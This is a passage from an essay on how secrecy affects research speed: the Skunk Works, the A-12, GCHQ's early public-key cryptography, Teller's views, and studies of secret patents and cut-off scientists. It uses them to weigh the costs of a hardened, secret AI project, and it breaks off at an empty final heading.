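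Groves and his colleagues didn't know how far ahead they were. In early 1944, Allied intelligence suggested that Germany's atomic work might have reached an advanced stage, so they were trading speed against secrecy while badly overestimating their closest rival. After the war, the Americans underestimated the Soviet Union. Weeks before the Soviet test in 1949, the CIA gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, almost four years after the actual test, according to MiGFlug.

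## Secret aircraft programs that moved fast, and one that failed

The Skunk Works, the secret aircraft division of the American company Lockheed, built some of the most advanced aircraft of the Cold War very quickly, without the abundant money and labour of the Manhattan Project. Its record is the best evidence that secret work doesn't have to be slow.

### How fast the secret aircraft were

The CIA had the U-2 spy plane built to photograph the Soviet Union from very high altitude. According to the National Security Archive (2013), a CIA official mailed a cheque for $1.25 million on 21 February 1955 to the home of Kelly Johnson, who ran Lockheed's Skunk Works. The agency was about to sign a $22.5 million contract for 20 aircraft, and Lockheed needed cash right away. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *"On This Date in History" Calendar* (2024) dates the prototype's first planned flight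 to 4 August, less than six months after the cheque was mailed. Lockheed's need for cash suggests that work had begun before the contract, so development probably took somewhat longer than that.

The F-117 was an attack aircraft shaped to reflect very little radar. Before building it, the Skunk Works made two small test aircraft under the code name Have Blue. In the memoir *Skunk Works*, Ben Rich, who succeeded Johnson, recalls winning that job in April 1976 and watching the first flight on 1 December 1977. The Air Force ordered the F-117 in November 1978, and the aircraft made its first official test flight on 18 June 1981, according to Lockheed Martin's *Ben Rich*.

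Three American aircraft that weren't secret give a rough comparison. The A-4 was a small, simple Navy jet, the YF-16 was the prototype of the F-16, and the F-15 was the Air Force's main fighter.

| Aircraft | Secret? | Ordered | First flight | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-4 | No | June 1952 | June 1954 | 24 |
| U-2 | Yes | Early 1955 | August 1955 | 5 to 6 |
| YF-16 | No | April 1972 | February 1974 | 22 |
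| Have Blue | Yes | April 1976 | December 1977 | 20 |
| F-15 | No | December 1969 | July 1972 | 31 |
| F-117 | Yes | November 1978 | June 1981 | 31 |

The U-2 was developed far faster than the A-4, but the later secret aircraft took about as long to develop as open ones. Matching the F-15's development time was an achievement for the F-117, a stranger aircraft that couldn't stay in the air without a computer constantly correcting it. Secrecy therefore needn't slow a project, though these dates don't show that it speeds one up.

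### How the Skunk Works worked

Johnson ran the division by 14 rules. One gave the program manager nearly complete control, and another restricted the number of people connected with a project "in an almost vicious manner". Lockheed Martin's *Kelly's 14 Rules* recommends listing in advance which military specifications an aircraft won't meet, and why.

The teams were small. About 80 shop workers built the Have Blue aircraft. A chart in the CIA's history of the U-2 shows about 357 people on the whole project, including staff at its test site and foreign bases. Of these, 25 worked at headquarters.

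Designers spent at least a third of their day on the shop floor, where a machinist could tell them that a drawing wouldn't work. Inspectors checked parts almost daily and reported directly to Rich. An order for a new aircraft system was three pages long, and the supplier's proposal was four. At Lockheed's main plant, the order was typically 185 pages and the proposal 1,200.

Rich also used existing parts where he could. Have Blue had a flight computer from the F-16, a navigation system from the B-52 bomber and engines meant for the Navy. Two aircraft and two years of tests cost about $30 million, which Rich puts at a third or a quarter of the usual price.

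### Small size, freedom and secrecy

None of these habits requires secrecy. In the late 1950s, for example, the Skunk Works built the first JetStar, a business jet, in eight months with 55 engineers. About a decade later it spent 27 months on the S-3, a Navy submarine hunter that flew at the same speed and altitude. Six people attended the final inspection of the JetStar's wooden model, while the Navy sent 300 to the S-3's. Rich concedes that the S-3 was more complex, but neither aircraft was secret, so secrecy can't explain the difference.

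Secrecy also didn't guarantee freedom from heavy oversight. The B-2 stealth bomber began as a secret program too. Rich counted 240 Lockheed and Air Force people on the stealth fighter when its tests began, and more than 2,000 Air Force auditors, engineers and other overseers at the B-2's assembly building. Rich was not a neutral source, since he had lost the B-2 contract to Northrop, but the difference is large.

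Secrecy helped when it reduced the number of officials involved. General Larry Welch, who planned the stealth fighter for the Air Force, recalled that only five people at headquarters had clearance for it. He met the Pentagon's research chief once a month to get decisions. "Because we were so highly classified, the bureaucracy was cut out," Welch said. The first $20 million for Have Blue came from a discretionary fund that bypassed the usual approval by Congress.

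Rich's figures allow a rough guess at what this was worth. General Electric sold jet engines to airlines for 20% less than to the Air Force, which means the Air Force paid 25% more. Rich blamed the 300 inspectors the Air Force kept on the production line. He also says that classification raises a manufacturer's costs by up to 25%. If both estimates are right, secrecy that keeps inspectors away could save about as much as it costs, while a secret project that still had inspectors would bear both costs.

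### What security cost even there

The 25% figure comes from a warning Johnson gave Rich in 1976, when the Air Force classified Have Blue as a special access program, a category with tighter rules than ordinary top-secret work. Johnson predicted that security would raise costs by 25% and cut efficiency until no work got done, and he told Rich to get the decision reversed or drop the project. Have Blue still flew, so his prediction about efficiency was wrong.

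The rules did slow the work. Nobody could be alone in a room with a blueprint, so if two machinists were using one and one went to the toilet, the other had to lock it away until he came back. Full background investigations took around nine months. Rich avoided the worst delays by persuading the Air Force to require full investigations only for the few technicians who needed to know how hard the aircraft was to detect by radar. He also won temporary clearances for 20 specialists and waivers for many veterans of earlier secret projects, but an AI company new to this level of security wouldn't have such veterans.

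Some of the precautions were absurd. The flight-test crew had coffee mugs showing the aircraft's nose poking out of a cloud. Security staff classified the mugs as top secret, so the crew had to lock them in a safe between coffee breaks.

With a fixed budget, a 25% rise in cost slows a project by 20%, because the money covers only 80% of the former work. If the customer pays the difference, the project may lose hardly any time. The Air Force wanted the Have Blue aircraft in 14 months and the first flew after 20, but the flat panels were hard to make and the mechanics went on strike, so security didn't cause all of the delay.

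Official cost records were too poor to check estimates like Rich's. The Joint Security Commission, which reviewed the security system for the Pentagon and the CIA in 1994, reported a common complaint among managers and members of Congress that nobody could know how much the government spent on security. Congress had cut the intelligence budget by 0.5% in fiscal 1993 out of frustration over this. The commission's *Executive Summary* called the system's inefficiency and cost unacceptable, which supports Rich's complaint but doesn't confirm his number.

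Secrecy also caused problems after the F-117 was finished. Most Air Force planners didn't know it existed, so they couldn't include it in their plans. Before its first missions in the 1991 Gulf War, the general in charge of air operations had plenty of technical data but feared losing the whole fleet in one night.

Rich says the Skunk Works had never had a leak or a known loss to spies before Have Blue, but its paperwork may have been less secure than that suggests. GAO's *Controls Over Classified Documents for a Special Access Program at Lockheed Corporation* (1986) found that Lockheed managed documents well in its regular classified programs, which government inspectors checked twice a year, but managed special access documents badly and couldn't account for some of them. The missing documents weren't necessarily stolen, but a spy could have taken them without anyone noticing.

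No country besides the United States had a stealth fighter in service until China did in 2017, more than three decades after the F-117. With a lead that long, Lockheed could lose a few months to security measures such as locked safes and still be far ahead, but the same delay could erase an AI company's three-month lead.

### The A-12

The Navy's A-12, also a stealth aircraft developed as a special access program, never flew. In January 1988, General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas agreed to develop the carrier-based attack plane for at most $4.8 billion, with a first flight in June 1990. By the time the Navy cancelled the contract in January 1991, it expected the work to cost $7.5 billion and the first flight to slip to September 1992, according to GAO's *A-12 Contract and Material* (1991). The government had spent $2.7 billion and received no aircraft.

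The Pentagon had an office whose job was to spot cost overruns early. Wayne Abba, a former analyst there, writes in *The A-12 Cost Overrun* (2026) that the A-12 program's classification shut the office out of routine oversight. The office got access on 26 March 1990, 26 months after the contract began. Within a day or two, its head, Gary Christle, reported that the work would run at least $1 billion over the limit. Christle told investigators for the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991) that the evidence was plain in the contractors' monthly cost reports.

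People with access to the program had seen the trouble despite the secrecy. A Navy cost analyst warned in 1989 of an overrun of about $200 million. That October, the Pentagon comptroller's staff predicted an overrun of $500 million and a year's delay, then withdrew the forecast when the Navy Secretary and John Betti, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, disagreed. Congress had also required standard cost reports on the aircraft (Congressional Research Service, 1989).

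The Navy's inquiry, led by its lawyer Chester Paul Beach, concluded that the existing controls would have revealed the problems if people had operated them properly. According to Abba, one admiral held back bad news about costs to avoid endangering approval of the program's next step. But the inquiry also recommended fixing gaps in oversight that security rules had caused.

Secrecy probably kept the overrun from Christle's office for eight months to a year after the Navy analyst's first warnings. It also weakened Christle's own warning when it came. Betti considered him very knowledgeable but "a new kid on the block" on the A-12, and trusted the Navy and the contractors instead. In late April, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told Congress that the program was sound. On 31 May the Navy ordered six aircraft for about $1.2 billion, and the next day the contractors admitted they couldn't absorb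 the overrun.

Security rules could also hinder people who were allowed to inspect the program. In January 1990, government cost analysts visiting General Dynamics had to leave their notes with the company for a security review, and one set went missing. The company then decided the missing notes had contained nothing classified. The Inspector General objected to a procedure that gave a contractor control over its reviewers' notes.

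The engineering trouble had other causes. The aircraft was about 8,000 pounds overweight, and *How the A-12 Went Down* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1991) reports that the contractors had too little experience with its advanced composite materials. It lists excessive secrecy as one of four causes of the failure, alongside protective Navy officials, timid bureaucrats and optimistic contractors. The two companies also kept technology from each other because they were competing to build another fighter.

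Compartmentalization may have done more damage than the lack of oversight. The contractors claimed in court that the government had withheld vital knowledge, including what it already knew about designing and building stealth aircraft. If so, the A-12's engineers were struggling with problems that people in other secret programs had already solved. The courts never decided whether this was true, because the evidence was secret.

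### What an AI project could copy

The Skunk Works method depended on small projects. In January 1981, the Pentagon's research chief, Bill Perry, warned Rich that the stealth bomber would be too big for it, because the Air Force would want five a month and Lockheed would need ten times the space and workforce. Rich thought the method suited runs of about 50 aircraft. An AI project with thousands of staff is well beyond that scale, though a core team within it might not be. If AI systems take over most of the research, as in the scenario AI 2027, the human staff could shrink to the size of the U-2 project's.

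A hardened AI project could easily copy the practice of putting engineers beside the workshop, by seating the people who design a training run next to those who prepare its data and keep its chips working. It would then have to put them all in one compartment, which RAND's strictest security level discourages. Having a single customer would be harder to copy, because an AI company earns its money from millions of users. A government that wanted to be the only customer would have to replace what those users pay.

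The aircraft programs differ most from an AI project in what they needed from outside. Have Blue needed six engines, and an Air Force major had them shipped by roundabout routes so that nobody knew where they were going. An AI project could not hide an order for hundreds of thousands of chips that way, although it might only need to hide what it did with them. Borrowed aircraft parts also stayed the same once they arrived. An AI project could likewise freeze its outside software and data at one version. That would work for a 20-month project, but one that ran for years would fall steadily further behind the outside world.

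An air-gapped AI project would also need outside ideas. Have Blue's shape relied on a formula that the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev had published openly in Moscow. An air-gapped project can still bring in published papers, as long as someone inside has time to read them and outside researchers keep publishing.

Keeping reviewers out is the easiest condition to reproduce and the most dangerous. During Have Blue's radar tests, a Lockheed engineer noticed an error that made the model look stealthier than it was, and didn't report it. Rich then rolled ball bearings, sized from the bad reading, across generals' desks to show how small the aircraft would look on radar. When an Air Force adviser with close ties to makers of radar-jamming equipment accused Lockheed of rigging the tests, Rich invited an MIT radar expert to check the model independently. The design passed, which Rich considered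 the turning point of the program.

Before it starts, an AI project could give a few outside reviewers clearances and the right to report to somebody who doesn't run it. Christle needed only a day or two to find the A-12's overrun, so this kind of review would slow the project very little. The reviewers would have to follow the project from the beginning, or its managers could dismiss them as newcomers too.

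## Secret research overtaken by open research: public-key cryptography and electronics

The Skunk Works got its stealth fighter into service decades before any rival could match it. GCHQ, Britain's code-making and code-breaking agency, had a much shorter lead in public-key cryptography. Its staff discovered this mathematical technique in the early 1970s and kept it secret, but American university researchers discovered it independently within a few years and published it.

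### The British discovery

Older codes use the same secret key to scramble and unscramble a message. Both sides need a copy before they can write to each other, so somebody has to deliver it safely. In public-key cryptography, the receiver makes two matching keys and publishes one. Anyone can scramble a message with the published key, but only the receiver's private key will unscramble it.

James Ellis of GCHQ took the idea of nonsecret encryption from an unknown engineer who worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories during the Second World War. As Schneier (1998) recounts in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, the engineer proposed having the receiver add noise to the telephone line while the other person spoke. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, but the receiver could subtract it, so the speaker needed no key.

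Ellis wanted to do the same for coded messages. According to The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography*, he wrote two classified papers in 1970 on what he called non-secret encryption, one on digital signals and one on analogue, and GCHQ released them decades later. He showed that such a code was possible, but his own scheme needed large tables and was thoroughly impractical.

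Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. It works because multiplying two prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from a very large product is hard. In a toy version, the receiver picks the primes 3 and 11 and publishes their product, 33, and the exponent 3. To send the number 4, the sender raises it to the third power to get 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The receiver raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4.

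To find the private exponent, the receiver subtracts one from each prime and multiplies the results to get 20. The private exponent is 7 because multiplying it by the public exponent, 3, gives 21, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. An eavesdropper who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can do the same calculation, so real keys use primes hundreds of digits long to make the splitting impractical.

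In 1974 Malcolm Williamson added a way for two people to agree on a shared key even if somebody is listening to the line. The three had now secretly found the main ideas of public-key cryptography, which later made other researchers famous.

| Discovery | At GCHQ | In the open | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The general idea | Ellis, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 6 years |
| The method now called RSA | Cocks, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | 4 years |
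| Key exchange | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 2 years |

GCHQ made its account public in December 1997. According to a note on the online copy of Singh's *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography* (1999), the computer security researcher Ross Anderson questioned whether the account was true. But Schneier reported that experts believed it, and *Going to War over Prime Numbers* reports that Whitfield Diffie accepted that GCHQ had invented the same thing in parallel.

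### Whether Britain lost more than the credit

GCHQ kept its papers on public-key cryptography secret for 27 years, but its lead lasted six years at most. Tighter security wouldn't have extended that lead, because Diffie and Hellman developed the idea without seeing the papers.

GCHQ's discovery stayed exclusive for as long as six years probably because very few people outside the secret agencies worked on cryptography in 1970. Quist, a specialist in nuclear secrecy, gives a faster example of independent discovery in *Security Classification of Information*. Physicists around the world were studying uranium in spring 1939, and within a few weeks of each other, three groups in three countries measured how many neutrons a splitting nucleus releases. AI today is much more like uranium physics in 1939, with many capable groups working on the same problems.

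Britain did little with those six years. Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret* says GCHQ reportedly hesitated to use the method because it wasn't sure it was foolproof. The worry was sensible, since a government that trusts a broken code can give away everything it sends. But secrecy made it harder to find out whether the method was secure, because only a few cleared people could try to break it, whereas any interested mathematician can look for flaws in a published method.

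Schneier thinks GCHQ also failed to see how useful its invention was. An army hands out keys through its chain of command, and soldiers rarely need to exchange secrets with strangers, while businesses and private citizens need to all the time. The British didn't see public-key cryptography as a solution to the problem of distributing keys, and they missed digital signatures. Signatures reverse the roles of the two keys. The sender uses the private key on a message, and anyone can use the public key to check who sent it.

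Diffie and Hellman introduced digital signatures along with the general idea of public-key cryptography in 1976. Their advantage was that they were thinking about civilians; they weren't necessarily better mathematicians than Ellis and his colleagues. GCHQ kept its work from the people whose problems it solved. Secrecy therefore probably did more harm by preventing uses than by slowing the mathematics, since Cocks and Williamson got their results quickly enough.

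Military users gained little from the head start either. The first military device with public-key cryptography, the American STU-III, appeared only in the 1980s, long after academics had explained the technique publicly. Civilians gained far more from the technique, since public keys and digital signatures are the foundation of most security protocols in regular use on the internet, according to the US government profile *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*.

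So Britain mainly lost the credit and a chance to shape a technology that later became very valuable. It can't have lost much practical advantage, because it had hardly used the discovery.

The secrecy may have helped Britain in one way. GCHQ reads other countries' messages as well as protecting Britain's, and publishing in 1970 would have helped everyone write codes that it couldn't break. According to Kantrowitz (1989), a physicist and engineer who argued for more openness in military technology, Bobby Inman made this objection to open research. Inman, a former director of the NSA, GCHQ's American counterpart, feared that a handful of mathematicians with no access to secrets would show other countries that their codes were weak, and might invent codes that the NSA couldn't break.

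If Inman was right, silence could have given the agencies up to six years of easier eavesdropping, though nobody outside them can say whether it did. Kantrowitz replied that if other countries' secret agencies would miss techniques that a few outsiders could find, as Inman's fear implied, the NSA could miss them too. Open research would then at least warn America about weaknesses in its own codes. The same consideration came up again in late 2026 over AI research on code-breaking.

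### Teller's comparison

Edward Teller, the Los Alamos physicist who later directed the development of the hydrogen bomb, thought the same thing happened across whole fields of technology. In *Training in Applied Science* (October 1965), he counted only two important fields in which the United States still had a substantial lead, electronic devices and high-speed computers. The country had not put much emphasis on secrecy in either field, and he thought ingenuity and speed had kept it ahead. He thought its lead was perhaps in doubt in atomic energy, which was full of secrets.

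In *Kicking the Secrecy Habit*, Teller (1973) urged the United States to abandon all scientific and technical secrecy, even if the Soviet Union didn't reciprocate. His best example was controlled fusion, the attempt to generate power by joining atomic nuclei. In 1958, after the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov had disclosed some of his country's work, the United States made public its own research on holding hot fuel in place with magnetic fields. By 1973 the most promising reactor design was the tokamak, a Soviet invention, so openness had given the Americans a better design than they had found on their own.

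His evidence on weapons was thinner. At Harvard in 1963, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Teller Asks Release Of Secrets by U.S*, he said the Russians probably knew all of America's secrets, including those it would discover in the next few years. He still said much the same in Reason's 1982 article *The Secrecy Charade*. He gave no evidence for this in either place, and he could hardly have known what Soviet laboratories knew.

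Teller would still have kept the movements of submarines and the blueprints of nuclear weapons secret. He also accepted that companies had kept know-how secret for long periods, because know-how takes so much explaining. But he thought secrecy was hopeless for anything a person could give away in a few sentences.

### The 1970 task force

In late 1969 the Defense Science Board (1970), which advises the Pentagon on technology, set up a task force on secrecy under the physicist Frederick Seitz. Most of the task force's members were scientists and engineers with long experience of defence work. Teller was one of them, so the task force's report is not independent support for his argument.

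The task force guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for about five years on average, and it advised the government not to count on more than one year for vital information. Spies could steal it, other countries could discover it independently, and officials and journalists leaked a great deal. The task force added that nobody had ever managed to keep the most important discoveries secret, such as the fact that an atomic bomb can be made to work.

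It proposed to cut the volume of classified technical information by as much as 90%. Research and most early development would be open. Classification would begin near the blueprint stage, with detailed drawings and special manufacturing techniques. Each secret would get an expiry date, usually one to five years away. The government could then guard the remaining secrets more strictly.

The task force thought that America might gain more than it lost from complete openness, even if no other country did the same. But it called this "not a practical proposal at the present time" because it didn't believe that the country would accept such a policy.

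The members also said that secrecy was making it harder for laboratories with highly classified work to recruit the most brilliant people, and one member predicted that American weapons research would be little better than mediocre within a decade. They warned that special access rules were more likely than not to "seriously impede difficult technical programs" by keeping out too many good minds. The A-12 fits that warning well, but nobody thought the F-117 mediocre, and it flew under the same kind of rules 11 years after the report.

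The task force gave several examples of openness helping research. It said America's lead in microwave electronics and computers grew greatly after the government decided in 1946 to release its wartime research. Work on peaceful nuclear reactors sped up after the government declassified that field in the mid-1950s. The members also doubted that the transistor, the tiny switch in every computer chip, would have developed so well in secret. They gave no figures for these effects and did not consider the financial cost of security.

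### Why electronics and bombs are hard to compare

The most obvious objection, which Teller himself mentioned, is that private companies had taken the initiative in electronics and computing, and they had civilian customers. A company that made a better transistor could sell it for radios and computers and spend the income on developing the next one, whereas a warhead designer has a single customer. Electronics could have advanced faster for this reason alone, even if each company had guarded its methods closely.

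Teller's own list also contains counterexamples. He thought America's leadership was in question in meteorology and oceanography, where scientists published most of their work. If he was right, openness alone didn't guarantee a lead.

The Soviet Union also tried much harder to catch up in bombs. In an interview published by the National Security Archive, Teller said that America had always spent well under 1% of its national product on nuclear explosives, and that the Soviet Union had no doubt spent at least 10%. His Soviet figure is a guess, but if it is even roughly right, the Soviets could have closed the gap through effort alone, so American secrecy isn't needed to explain why the lead shrank.

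Bomb research also runs out of useful things to discover. Once a country can destroy any target it needs to, a better design adds little, so a slower rival catches up by reaching the same point. In that interview Teller said that with very big explosions, size no longer mattered much. The Los Angeles Times' *So China Has the Latest Technology?*, a 1999 opinion piece by someone who had helped to set requirements for American warheads, says those requirements never had much to do with military reality. A faster computer, by contrast, is nearly always worth having, so a leader in computing can keep pulling away for decades, as America did.

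It is fairer to compare the same field before and after its secrets came out. In *Secrecy versus Openness*, the historian George Dyson says he thinks Teller was right about digital computing, where America chose openness. The foundations came partly from military work. John von Neumann set out the logical design of a new computer in a 1945 report written under a government contract, and later reports from Princeton developed it. *Digital Computer Industry*, an NSA history, says that these Princeton reports and a series of lectures in Philadelphia can be said to have laid the foundation for the modern computer industry. Companies and universities could build on these ideas even though the government had paid for them.

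Even in electronics, the release of wartime research coincided with the growth of a huge civilian market, so we can't tell how much of the later lead came from each. Teller was probably right that openness helped electronics, but his comparison can't show how much secrecy slowed work on nuclear weapons.

Like computing, AI has enormous civilian markets and no obvious end point, which suggests that secrecy would hurt AI research more than it hurt bomb design. Yet the leading AI companies stopped publishing their best methods and still sped up, partly because each had thousands of staff who could talk freely to each other. Strict compartments would restrict those internal conversations, which a ban on publishing does not.

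### The reply from defenders of secrecy

Defenders of secrecy can accept most of this and still want to classify research. Quist describes at length how classification slows science, but also points out that one of its purposes is to delay an adversary. A secret that lasts only two years may be worth keeping if those two years matter. A government therefore has to weigh the delay it causes others against the delay it causes itself.

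Seitz, who later led the task force, and Eugene Wigner pointed out the weakness of one-sided openness after American and Soviet scientists met in Geneva in 1955 to discuss atomic energy. They wrote that America would find it very hard to stay ahead if the other side learned everything the Americans knew while the Americans stayed ignorant of its discoveries. The tokamak was a success for openness because the Soviets published too.

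Old secrets may also hold back newcomers. Teller claimed that secrecy had seriously hampered almost none of the countries that set out to build a nuclear bomb. But Quist adds that governments weighing the delays that secrecy causes must consider the special circumstances of weapons of mass destruction. Information that no longer interested the Soviet Union might still have saved a weaker state some work. An AI method that every leading company already knows may likewise be valuable to a terrorist group or a small state.

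The best argument for secrecy is that it can help in the short term. In 1945 a committee under the physicist Richard Tolman advised the government on which Manhattan Project science to release. It doubted that concealment could help national security in the long term. If war was likely within five or ten years, it thought there were probably good reasons to keep close control of much scientific information, but it warned that this would weaken the country "disastrously" perhaps 20 years later. Kantrowitz also conceded that secrecy can work for a short time in a crisis, before people in a new organisation learn to abuse it for their own advancement.

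If AI systems are about to take over AI research, the next two years could matter far more than the following twenty. Damage to recruitment and to the wider scientific community would then matter less, because it builds up slowly. Daily delays would still matter as much as ever, since a researcher waiting for a file from another compartment loses the time right away. A 1946 report on America's wartime science, quoted by Quist, found that enemy scientists had often discovered closely guarded techniques on their own, and that secrecy had "merely slowed down our own production".

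The task force's estimates look more encouraging for AI than they did for weapons. A secret that lasts only a year is of limited use to a missile programme that takes a decade, but an AI company that is three or four months ahead needs to keep its secrets for only a few months, because by then its rivals would have reached the same point.

The task force's rule about what to classify would also spare AI researchers the worst restrictions. Model weights and detailed training recipes are close to blueprints, so the company would guard those and let its staff discuss general ideas. But this would expose the kind of brief insight that RAND's experts thought could leak in a phone call. A company with a three-month lead could still benefit from guarding such an idea, even though Teller would have said that nobody can keep it secret for long, because the company only needs a few months.

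## What happened to researchers' output when knowledge was cut off

Teller's comparison of bombs with computers couldn't separate the effect of secrecy from the effects of money and civilian demand. Three natural experiments come closer to doing so. In each, an outside event cut some researchers off from knowledge or colleagues but affected similar researchers much less, so economists could compare the two groups.

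### Secret patents in the Second World War

In July 1940, Congress let the US Patent Office order inventors to keep an invention secret if disclosing it might harm national defence. While the order lasted, the inventor got no patent and couldn't appeal. From 1941, an inventor who disclosed the secret risked two years in prison.

In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) traced what happened to these inventions. The office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders during the war, roughly one for every 25 applications. In the peak years, it ordered secrecy for more than half of the applications in radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. Officials rarely lifted an order early, because four agencies had to agree and the process took two to six months. On 30 November 1945, the office cancelled nearly all the orders.

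Officials had picked the more important inventions for secrecy, so Gross couldn't simply compare secret patents with open ones. But the mass release meant that some inventions stayed secret much longer than others. Secret inventions from 1940 waited about two and a half years longer for their patents than open ones in the same field, while those from early 1945 waited hardly any longer. This let Gross compare inventions kept secret for long and short periods, and compare both with open patents from the same field and year.

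Long secrecy reduced the number of inventions that built on the secret ones. Among inventors without contracts from the government's wartime research agency, a secret patent filed in 1945, which stayed secret for less time, was about 13 percentage points more likely to receive at least one later citation than one filed in 1940, after adjustments. The gap appeared in patents filed three or four years after the original and then faded. Other inventors lost a few years of follow-up work but did not lose the ideas permanently.

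The loss appeared only in citations by others, as patent holders cited their own secret inventions as often as before. Gross also found no detectable loss for government contractors' inventions. These contractors could ask for permission to share a secret with military suppliers.

The secrecy seems to have worked. Gross tracked the use, in other patents and in books, of 1,143 words that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents, such as the names of new materials. Until 1945, words from secret patents spread no faster than words from open ones. Use of the secret patents' words jumped once the secrecy orders ended. This shows that the inventions stayed out of print, but not whether spies had them. Gross also left out the Manhattan Project's patents, so the result doesn't conflict with Fuchs's leaks to the Soviet Union.

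Some firms with secret inventions also patented less after the war. The estimates imply that a firm whose wartime patents in a field were all secret was about 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in the late 1940s than a firm with almost no secret patents. The difference lasted until at least 1960. Small firms and firms without government contracts accounted for most of the difference. Some of them may have kept inventing but stopped filing patents.

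Inventions kept secret also lost sales. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new chemical terms from wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared, but in 1944 and 1946 almost none from secret patents did. By 1949 the difference had disappeared.

The main weakness is that Gross compared inventions with each other, so the study can't show how much total invention fell. The fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war, which suggests the overall damage may have been small.

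### Scientists cut off by the First World War

The patent orders kept new inventions from outsiders, while the First World War cut established scientists off from research they relied on. It separated scientists in Britain, France and later the United States from those in Germany and Austria-Hungary. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies until 1926.

In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) measured how far contact fell. For one German chemistry journal, they checked the dates stamped on issues when they arrived at Harvard's library.

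| Year | Time for the journal to reach Harvard | International conferences that excluded Germans |
|---|---|---|
| Before the war | 26 days | No general ban |
| 1917 | About 500 days | Hardly any conferences took place |
| 1919 | About 150 days | All |
| 1921 | About 100 days | About 60% |
| 1927 | Nearly the pre-war time | Under 15% |

The share of scientists' citations that went to recent research from the enemy side fell by about 85%. Scientists kept citing enemy research from before the war, so the drop was probably due to not knowing about the newer work rather than to hostility.

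Iaria and colleagues followed 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930 and counted their papers in 160 leading journals. They compared scientists whose fields had relied on the best research from enemy countries with those whose fields had relied on the best research from home. American biochemists, for example, had depended heavily on Germany. Before the war, 32% of their citations to leading research went to countries that became the enemy, compared with 6% for American biologists.

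After 1914, the biochemists published about 33% fewer papers a year relative to the biologists. The output of physicists in Italy, who had relied even more on foreign research, fell by an estimated 55% relative to a field that had relied only on leading research from home. These scientists also produced less work that earned a Nobel Prize nomination.

Losing access to the top 1% of papers, ranked by citations, did about twice as much harm as losing access to the top 3%. The output of the more productive half of scientists also fell 5 to 15 times as much, in absolute terms, as that of the other half. If an AI project's progress depends on a few exceptional researchers, the average slowdown across researchers could therefore understate the project's slowdown.

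War also disrupts science by drafting students and diverting professors into weapons work. Iaria and colleagues checked for this by leaving out chemists, adjusting for war deaths and comparing fields within the same side, and the loss remained. They couldn't separate the effect of missing journals from that of missing conferences, letters and visits, because the war cut off all of these together. The affected scientists still hadn't caught up by 1930, three years after journals were again arriving almost on time. Either the lost personal contact mattered a great deal, or missing a few years of research set them back for longer than the interruption lasted.

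### American scientists with Chinese colleagues

The third experiment is more recent and much milder. In August 2018, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, asked universities to look into undisclosed foreign funding. By July 2021, its investigations had involved at least 214 scientists, and 90% of the cases concerned China.

*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared two groups of life scientists in the United States: 35,140 who had published with a colleague in China between 2010 and 2014, and 78,086 who had published only with colleagues in other foreign countries. From 2019 to 2021, the group with Chinese colleagues published about 2% fewer medical and life-science papers than the comparison predicted, and those papers received about 10% fewer citations.

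Citations may have dropped because the papers were weaker or because other scientists avoided citing people under suspicion. Jia and colleagues couldn't separate the two effects. The pandemic could also have hurt work with China more than work with other countries, but the gap opened in 2019, before the pandemic began.

Interviews with 12 scientists help explain the losses. Two had their NIH funding suspended, and one had to close a laboratory almost entirely. Others lost access to Chinese students, equipment and laboratories, or moved to new topics because they no longer dared to start joint projects. Few of the 35,140 scientists had been investigated, so most of the effect must have come from caution and lost contacts rather than formal penalties.

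### Whether China lost as much

Later work found similar losses outside medicine. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) matched 6,926 American scientists and engineers who had often published with Chinese colleagues to 13,685 who had worked with foreign colleagues but none from China. The first group received 17.5% less federal funding a year than expected from the comparison with the second group. By the end of 2021, 92% of the first group were still publishing, compared with 95% of the second.

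Many researchers changed topics, which made up for some of the lost funding. But in the fields with the most departures, including electronics and nanotechnology, those who changed topics lost even more. Scientists who change topics also tend to receive fewer citations for their new work.

Studies disagree about how much China lost. Jia and colleagues found that the fields hit hardest in the United States also grew more slowly in China, relative to 48 other countries, and suggested that both countries had lost. In *Building a Wall Around Science*, Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) followed researchers instead of fields. They found that ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States became 8 to 11% less productive, but researchers in China who had relied on American science lost little or nothing.

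Flynn and colleagues followed the people who depended on American research, so their study tests China's losses more directly than the field-level evidence, which is only a correlation. China was also becoming less dependent on foreign colleagues. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) reports that citations to papers written entirely within China rose from about 15% below the world average in 2018 to about the average in 2025. China's joint papers with foreigners were still cited more, so it still benefited from working with them.

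The timing is also disputed. Flynn and colleagues date the decline from 2016, two years before the investigations, while Jia and colleagues saw no relative decline until 2019. The difference may be due to the groups they studied. The earlier decline was among ethnically Chinese researchers, including people from third countries and people with no professional ties to China. Flynn and colleagues concluded that perceived hostility had driven these researchers away from American science or made them more cautious, even where no rule applied to them.

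These results give some support to Hendrycks's warning that strict security would make American AI companies lose many researchers with ties to rival countries. Companies could lose the work of researchers who fail to get a clearance, and those who keep their jobs could also produce less. The effect on recruitment would take longer to appear. After 2016, ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to start a doctorate in the United States, which reduces the number of candidates for companies to hire only once those students would have graduated.

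### What a hardened AI project would lose

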